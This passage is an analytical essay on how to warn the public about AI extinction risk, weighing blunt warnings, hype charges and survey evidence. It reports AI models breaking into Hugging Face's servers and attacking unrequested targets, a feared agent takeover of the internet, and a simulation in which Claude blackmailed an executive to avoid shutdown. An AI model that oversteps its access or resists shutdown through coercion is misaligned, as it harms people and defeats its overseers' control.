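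It is less clear what the honest message would be. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question, so about half or more gave lower odds. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates don't. But Hinton, the laureate who speaks most about extinction, puts the odds at 10 or 20 percent, while Soares and Yudkowsky titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A dismissive person could fairly ask Soares what he thinks he knows that Hinton doesn't. To be candid, speakers must give their own view, and perhaps also admit how many of their colleagues think the risk is lower.

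Soares also thinks that soft requests backfire. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to mention extinction explicitly and ask for strong, enforceable rules. The bill's enforcement provisions were very weak to begin with, legislators soon removed them, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weakened a little more. Soares concluded the opposite. Ted Cruz and JD Vance were arguing that AI regulation would help China or the big incumbents, which he took as a sign that politicians had not understood the issue as one of survival. He hardly blamed them, since people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He calls such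 requests "fishy". If he is right, timid requests add to the suspicion that the warnings serve some commercial purpose. He admits, though, that the bill's failure fits his friend's reading as well as his own.

His more direct evidence comes from responses to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. That is a good response for a book with that title. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. The friend from SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that courage working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023.

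### The letter and the sentence of 2023

Two well-known warnings from 2023 were blunt in different ways. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter put much of its warning as questions, including whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but it also openly claimed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and wrote in Time magazine that it understated the danger and asked for too little.

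No laboratory paused. Dario Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" at the time. He argues that models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to warning early, but it addresses only what researchers could have done with the time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately. Governments could have started on those tools in 2023, even if researchers had little to learn from GPT-4.

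The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 dropped the request. Dan Hendrycks, its director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to PopSci. He wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of "doomers" were worried, since many people in the field shared the concern privately. He also told the New York Times that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity helped rival chief executives and their academic critics sign the same sentence, but it also committed the executives to nothing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared them to people shouting "hold me back!" and called the statement a form of bluffing, though he thought most of them meant well.

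### September 2026

By the summer of 2026 people inside the companies were talking more freely. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused its own model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' statement that month was more restrained. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, and warned that AI progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results, but it did not mention extinction.

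On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

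In another thread he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes another post in which he told readers not to underestimate the technology and said that systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight" were coming soon. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports 104 million views by the next day.

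Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied within hours (Ali, 2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10 percent over the coming ten years. Anthropic was doing what it could, he added, but so far it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. He also considered the current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, though the headline omits this.

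Researchers had resigned over safety before without causing much stir. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that people were less receptive to those earlier warnings, and that the Hugging Face incident and striking scientific results had since made them more so. He also suggests that fear sells. Both explanations seem plausible, and if he is right that people had become more receptive, Coxon's bluntness explains less of his reach than its admirers might hope.

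On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons that both predate Coxon's resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

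His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would get access to each company much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. He had changed his mind since January, when he thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls Anthropic's commitment the first time a laboratory had promised to act without waiting for the others, but considers the measures modest.

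The heads of the rival companies agreed surprisingly quickly. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct", according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of AI safety concerns. On the same Saturday, Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property.

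### Answering the charge of hype

Coxon plainly meant to make people believe that AI is more capable than they had thought. Those who favour blunt warnings see this as part of warning people, because someone who thinks of AI as an error-prone chatbot will not see how it could kill anyone, let alone everyone. They also think AI is in fact very capable, and if they are right, saying so is not hype.

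The summer's break-ins partly support them, and so does OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lambert counts that result among the year's breakthroughs. But "hack anything" and "any field overnight" go well beyond either. Coxon presented them as forecasts, but a listener who missed the word "soon" would overestimate what models can do now. Speaking plainly about the stakes doesn't make it easier to be exact about what models can do.

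Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an executive's motives don't affect how a very intelligent machine would behave, in reply to the charge that the warnings serve AI companies. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online companion to their book, they recommend studying the technology instead of the press releases, and say they warned Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI. In testimony on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the claim that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", but he granted that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

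They also argue that a call to stop a product is a poor way to sell it. This is a strong argument for MIRI, whose proposal would shut down the main business of every frontier company, and for Coxon, who left the industry altogether. It is weaker for Amodei. His essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress "will still seem fast". He expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". A critic could quote that sentence as proof of a sales pitch. Anthropic's one immediate commitment, letting outside evaluators in, would not by itself slow anything down, although the company did delay training its next model in November. Amodei's warning could be entirely true even though he was asking for something his company could accept.

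### Odds and dates

People who agree on speaking plainly disagree about numbers. Hubinger gave a percentage and a period. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, and when the BBC pressed him he said two years in the worst case, or six months to a year in a scenario with swarms of AI agents. Amodei used almost the same interval for a much smaller disaster, the loss of the internet, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A casual listener could easily confuse the two forecasts and conclude that Amodei, a chief executive, expects extinction within about a year.

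The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement. Anyone who believes it puts the chance of catastrophe, given a capable enough system, close to 1. Their overall probability of catastrophe is therefore nearly the same as the chance that somebody builds the system, so quoting it would amount to a forecast of AI progress. The conditional describes the danger without implying that such a system is coming soon, or at all. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know how urgently to act.

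Putting a number on the risk has also drawn criticism. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate, even though no field has a track record of predicting such an event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He does not object to all estimates, and told a conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going really badly.

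Hubinger's figure is open to the same misreading. Maxwell applied it to a future "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's own sentence did not include that condition, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure already accounts for the safeguards he expects. If it does not, he would put the actual risk lower. A speaker who wanted to be plain could say in half a sentence which was meant.

The case for giving a number anyway is that "could kill all humans" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-two chance, and people would act very differently on each. A number also commits the speaker to a claim that people can partly check. Hubinger's estimate implies at least a 10 percent chance that a system capable of killing everyone will exist by 2036, and people will be able to compare that with how far AI has come. They will find it much harder to check how likely such a system would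 be to kill everyone.

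## The case for warning less, or for warning of nearer harms

Two groups that agree on little else want less talk of extinction. One thinks the warnings frighten people away from a useful technology. The other doesn't mind people worrying about AI, as long as they worry about harm it is doing now or could soon do to their jobs and families.

### Frightening people away

David Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and had caused a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). At Davos in January he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). By June he was calling AI "the new climate change", a supposedly imminent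 catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

After Coxon's resignation in September, Sacks told reporters "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). It would be odd for Anthropic to arrange such an attack on itself just before its expected stock-market listing.

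Critics on the left also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, but most of them, unlike Sacks, doubt that AI is as powerful as its makers claim. Sacks told Fox Business that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and in August he wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". He objects that the warnings might lead to what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects that companies would have to wait for it to approve their models while Chinese developers carried on. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's reply that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Those exemptions weaken the charge that the rules would shut out start-ups, though a rival big enough to train frontier models would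 get no exemption.

Gavin Baker, another investor, complained on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that Amodei was adding to the public's dislike of AI, which increased opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. If he is right, warnings reduce demand for AI, whereas people who call them criti-hype think they increase it.

Sales figures give Baker little support. Anthropic gives more warnings than its rivals, and by August it was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. Kahn attributes much of the growth to its coding tools, so the warnings may have had nothing to do with it, but the warnings can't have driven away many customers.

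Baker could still be right about the industry as a whole. A company that warns may win customers by looking careful, while the dislike it stirs up falls on every AI company that wants to build a data centre. Both predictions about demand could then be true, for different people. Polls fit this reading. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, yet they use it more and more.

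Amodei denies that he or any other AI leader is the main cause of the public's mood. He calls it "a crisis of trust" and thinks companies will end it only by delivering what they promised, such as cures for cancer. People also worry about things other than extinction. In one Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Fortune (2025) that most people fear "immediate harms" such as cheating, bias and job loss more than existential risk. But Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, so he may bear more responsibility for the public's mood than he admits.

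### The airline comparison

Airlines faced a similar choice. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against advertising with pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

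Pan Am departed from the custom in the 1980s, when it responded to hijacking and bomb threats against transatlantic flights with a campaign insisting that it was safe. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says the disaster finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe". Airlines now talk about safety mainly in the legally required briefing, which many have turned into a short film or a song.

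Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. In Gioino's view, engineers, corporate buyers and investors see such talk as diligence, while everyone else concludes that AI is dangerous.

This is good advice about advertisements, but Pan Am's mistake was to promise safety, which the bomb disproved. An AI disaster would confirm Amodei's warnings, although it would also ruin Anthropic's reputation as the careful company. Airlines could also stay quiet because governments certify aircraft and investigators publish reports on crashes, and AI has far less of either. Silence also helped the airlines sell tickets. Hinton and Coxon have no such commercial interest, so it is hard to see why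 they should follow the same rule.

Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, worries less about business than about "millions of normal people" who are too busy with jobs and families to follow the subject and panic when they hear that AI agents have gone rogue. He would treat the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He also names an obstacle to each of the usual disaster stories: bioweapons are very hard to make, launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and most large banks keep offline backups.

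Sharp accepts that self-improving AI will exist soon, if it doesn't already. He doubts that it would have malicious aims of its own, or that people would be helpless if it did. The obstacles he describes are real, but each blocks only one route to catastrophe, and someone who fears a system that can outwit its makers need not assume it would take any particular route. His case for warning less also depends entirely on the risk being small. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade were about right, warnings would be justified even if they alarmed some busy people.

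### Normal technology

Other opponents of extinction talk would rather discuss what AI does now. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI in September, and that this has happened about once a year since the 2023 open letter. Sinha thinks the panic over rogue minds and the utopian hype both rest on bad metaphors that misdirect the public's concern.

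The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species with a will of its own. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

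The position has since become easier to distinguish from scepticism about AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow that transformation, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. They call people who take only the power seriously "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. This group includes many AI chief executives. It also includes some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions against any change.

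Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They don't ask anyone to keep quiet, but someone who followed their approach would talk less about what a future model might do and more about which hospitals, banks and public agencies are unprepared for it. That would give the audience something useful to do. The AI-assisted hacks of autumn 2026 support this approach, since ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

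Bottlenecks are less reassuring when AI acts without permission. A hospital can take years to adopt a new tool, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers without Hugging Face adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, which AI has rapidly got better at, and open-ended tasks such as research, where expert reviewers rejected AI agents' papers. It is easy to check whether a break-in worked, so their account implies that AI should get good at hacking early.

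### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners believe AI could cause extinction and still advise against campaigning on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons: people become defensive when reminded of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

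They did test the advice itself, in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero.

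Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, calls extinction the worst theme "across all demographics". That is an overstatement, because extinction came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

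One badly chosen message could also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition, but they recorded only which ones people found compelling. A theme can rank last of six and still move many people. The winning theme may also produce less political action than its score suggests, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

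Trippenbach and colleagues also argued that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not mobilised the public. That argument looked more convincing in 2025 than it does now. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's 100 million views with the 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

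But Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen partly because it was angry about data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose by the spring. If so, a concrete grievance, such as electricity bills, made people more receptive to the extinction warning, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues would predict. View counts are also a poor measure of mobilisation, because people can look at a post without acting on it.

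The researchers hope that laws prompted by nearer harms will also protect against catastrophe. Outrage over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would be useful against more dangerous models. They concede that the outrage could equally lead only to age limits for chatbots.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would object that this is the watered-down public message it complains about. The objection seems fair if campaigners want a law mainly to prevent extinction but talk only about children. It is weaker if the law would help children in the way they claim.

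Nearer harms also differ in what they imply about AI. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without being very capable, so warning of that harm gives listeners little reason to think AI is powerful. A warning that AI will take people's jobs implies that it can do those jobs, which is close to what an AI company would tell their employers. Job loss, the theme that scored best, is therefore one of the easiest to turn into an advertisement for AI.

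### Testing the distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes one version, in which companies talk about extinction to take newspaper space from stories about plagiarism and water use. He rejects this account of their motives, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But the survey is evidence only about motives, and sincere warnings take up just as much newspaper space.

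Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI make individuals care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

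One group read five headlines, with opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

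| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
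| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of these results supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and found no such fall. A rough calculation from its published P value suggests the true effect is between about −0.2 and +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one. The other effects on immediate harms were all increases, though most could easily be due to chance.

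Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that a threat to humanity's existence matters no more than biased algorithms or misinformation. People may have used the scale to express how seriously they take a subject, which would make it a crude measure of whether existential warnings distract them from immediate harms.

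The clearest effect was that extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. But the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi noted that this might mix different things. Someone who gave a higher rating may have come to think AI is more powerful, or only that it is more dangerous.

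The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than Hoes's own summary. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her caution is right, because the experiments test only one way distraction might happen. Participants who read about extinction did not have to skip other news to do so, and the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, so readers may never learn about the bias.

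Five headlines in one sitting also differ from the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. Repetition might tire people of the whole subject, or make them worry about every kind of AI risk. Internet searches provide slight evidence for the second possibility. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 alongside a far larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. Interest in a present harm seems to have raised interest in extinction, though this was one episode and the effect ran from the nearer harm to the distant one.

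Lawmakers can deal with fewer worries at once than survey participants can, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence loses that month for other problems. How much this matters probably depends on the harm. Audits and liability rules could cover both chatbots that hurt children and models that help people make weapons, so work on one could help with the other. A law on testing frontier models would do nothing about electricity bills or biased hiring programs, so people who care most about those problems have more reason to resent the time spent on extinction.

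## Whether warnings make people think AI is more capable

If extinction warnings work as advertisements, people who hear one should end up thinking AI is more capable than they had thought. Researchers have rarely measured this. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, but their question didn't separate how powerful people think AI is from how dangerous they think it is. The best evidence since then comes from research designed to answer a different question.

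### A packet called Doomsday

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, changes what people believe about it. They paid Americans without computer science training to answer questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages, and then answer questions again. They kept 815 of the 900 responses, dropping people who did badly on a short reading test.

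Four of the packets explained a technology in a neutral tone. Two covered large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which companies use to suggest films and products. One packet in each pair used human-like language. The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", went to 97 people. It contained unedited excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down.

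Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet, an extinction warning, only to check that an hour's reading could change anyone's mind. But they also asked readers what AI will be able to do. They asked whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, and at least as good as human teachers at managing children's education. They also asked whether AI would replace human experts or only help them. The table compares the Doomsday readers with the readers of the four neutral packets.

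| Belief | Change after Doomsday | P value | Change after the neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will match doctors (% of people) | −4 | 0.32 | −6 to 0 |
| AI will match teachers (% of people) | +4 | 0.21 | −1 to +4 |
| AI will replace experts (% of people) | +9 | 0.03 | −3 to +4 |
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.32 | 0.001 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
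| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | below 0.001 | +0.05 to +0.13 |

The packet clearly made people gloomier about AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. The share of readers who expected AI to match doctors fell from 35 to 31 percent, and the share who expected it to match teachers rose by about 4 points. Either change could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published P values suggests that the true change is between a fall of 12 points and a rise of 4 for doctors, and between a fall of 2 and a rise of 10 for teachers. So the packet probably didn't convince large numbers of sceptics that AI would match these professionals, but it could have had a modest effect that a study of 97 people was too small to detect.

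The nine-point rise in the share of people who expect AI to replace experts is the result most favourable to the critics. But Hou and colleagues tested thirteen outcomes, so it wouldn't be surprising for one to reach a P value of 0.03 by chance, and the rise is not statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The question was also partly about employers, since a firm can replace an expert with something worse and cheaper.

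Agreement with statements about loss of control fell after people read any of the packets, but it fell least after Doomsday. It fell because Hou and colleagues, to avoid repeating themselves, used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Beforehand, for example, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they judged whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues did not compare the packets in this way, but doing so shows that the Doomsday readers ended up between about 0.15 and 0.6 points more worried than the others. This is probably the best sign in the study that the warning raised a capability belief, because someone who thinks that people could not switch a machine off has to think the machine is fairly powerful.

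The results for the neutral packets are also a reason not to read too much into the results for doctors and teachers. The LLM packets included OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's answers on difficult tests to those of PhD students. The announcement is close to an advertisement for the model's capability, yet people who read these packets did not become more likely to expect AI doctors either. Perhaps less than an hour of reading can't change that belief.

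Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because the Doomsday excerpts state directly that AI is powerful. One passage suggests that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". In another, Hinton abandons his old view that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Readers who came away more impressed by AI may simply have believed these statements. The critics claim that talk of danger raises capability beliefs by itself, but the Doomsday packet mixes the danger with direct claims of power on nearly every page.

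### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics have long suspected that words such as "thinks" and "decides" lead people to overestimate AI. Emily Bender objects to the term "hallucination" for a model's false statements, since it may suggest that the model has experiences. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues edited the same articles to use more or less of this kind of language. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models think and make decisions, and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

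Human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies taken together, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether people believed AI would match teachers. Among people who read about LLMs, the evidence on that belief leaned slightly towards an effect, but the data were only 1.6 times likelier if the wording mattered than if it didn't. It may still deserve another look because it is a belief about capability. Hou and colleagues note that Inie, Bender and two co-authors also found in 2024 that human-like language did not change people's trust in an AI system.

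Telling people something different about what AI is may affect their beliefs more than changing the wording does. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect its title describes. Calling a model a companion is a claim about what it is, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims fixed and mostly changed the verbs. Both results make sense if readers respond more to what is claimed than to how it is phrased. If so, speakers who want to avoid hype should worry less about writing that a model "wants" something than about what they say it can do.

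People who read the doomsday warning used slightly more human-like language when they later described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, and elsewhere they treat anything under 3 as inconclusive. The study also used different pictures before and after the reading.

### Estimates that rise after a warning

Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, reported ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks. In each survey, 50 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included a Vox article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and a video of Elon Musk. The average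 estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

Georgiadis also had people list the events most likely to cause extinction. After the warning, 40 percent moved AI up the list or added it for the first time, and this share ranged from 26 to 64 percent across the ten surveys. There was no control group, so some people may have changed their lists because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The study is also from early 2023, when most people had only just heard of ChatGPT, and an audience today would start with different views of AI.

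Support for military involvement in AI did not rise. If the warnings had mainly taught people that AI is a very powerful weapon, one might expect at least some of them to want their own army to have it. This is only weak evidence about whether the warnings made AI seem more capable, because many people dislike weapons they consider effective.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after Nate Soares's book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI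 would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on "largely unimpeded".

The average answer rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose from seven ranges and the median jumps when it crosses from one range to the next. People who had come to the subject recently changed their answers most. Of 15 who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered theirs. Of ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised theirs.

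The attendees had chosen to go to an evening event about the end of the world, and 93 percent of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement before it began. The speaker is also a co-author of the paper. Still, the pattern among newcomers seems plausible, and anonymous polling would have reduced the pressure to please him.

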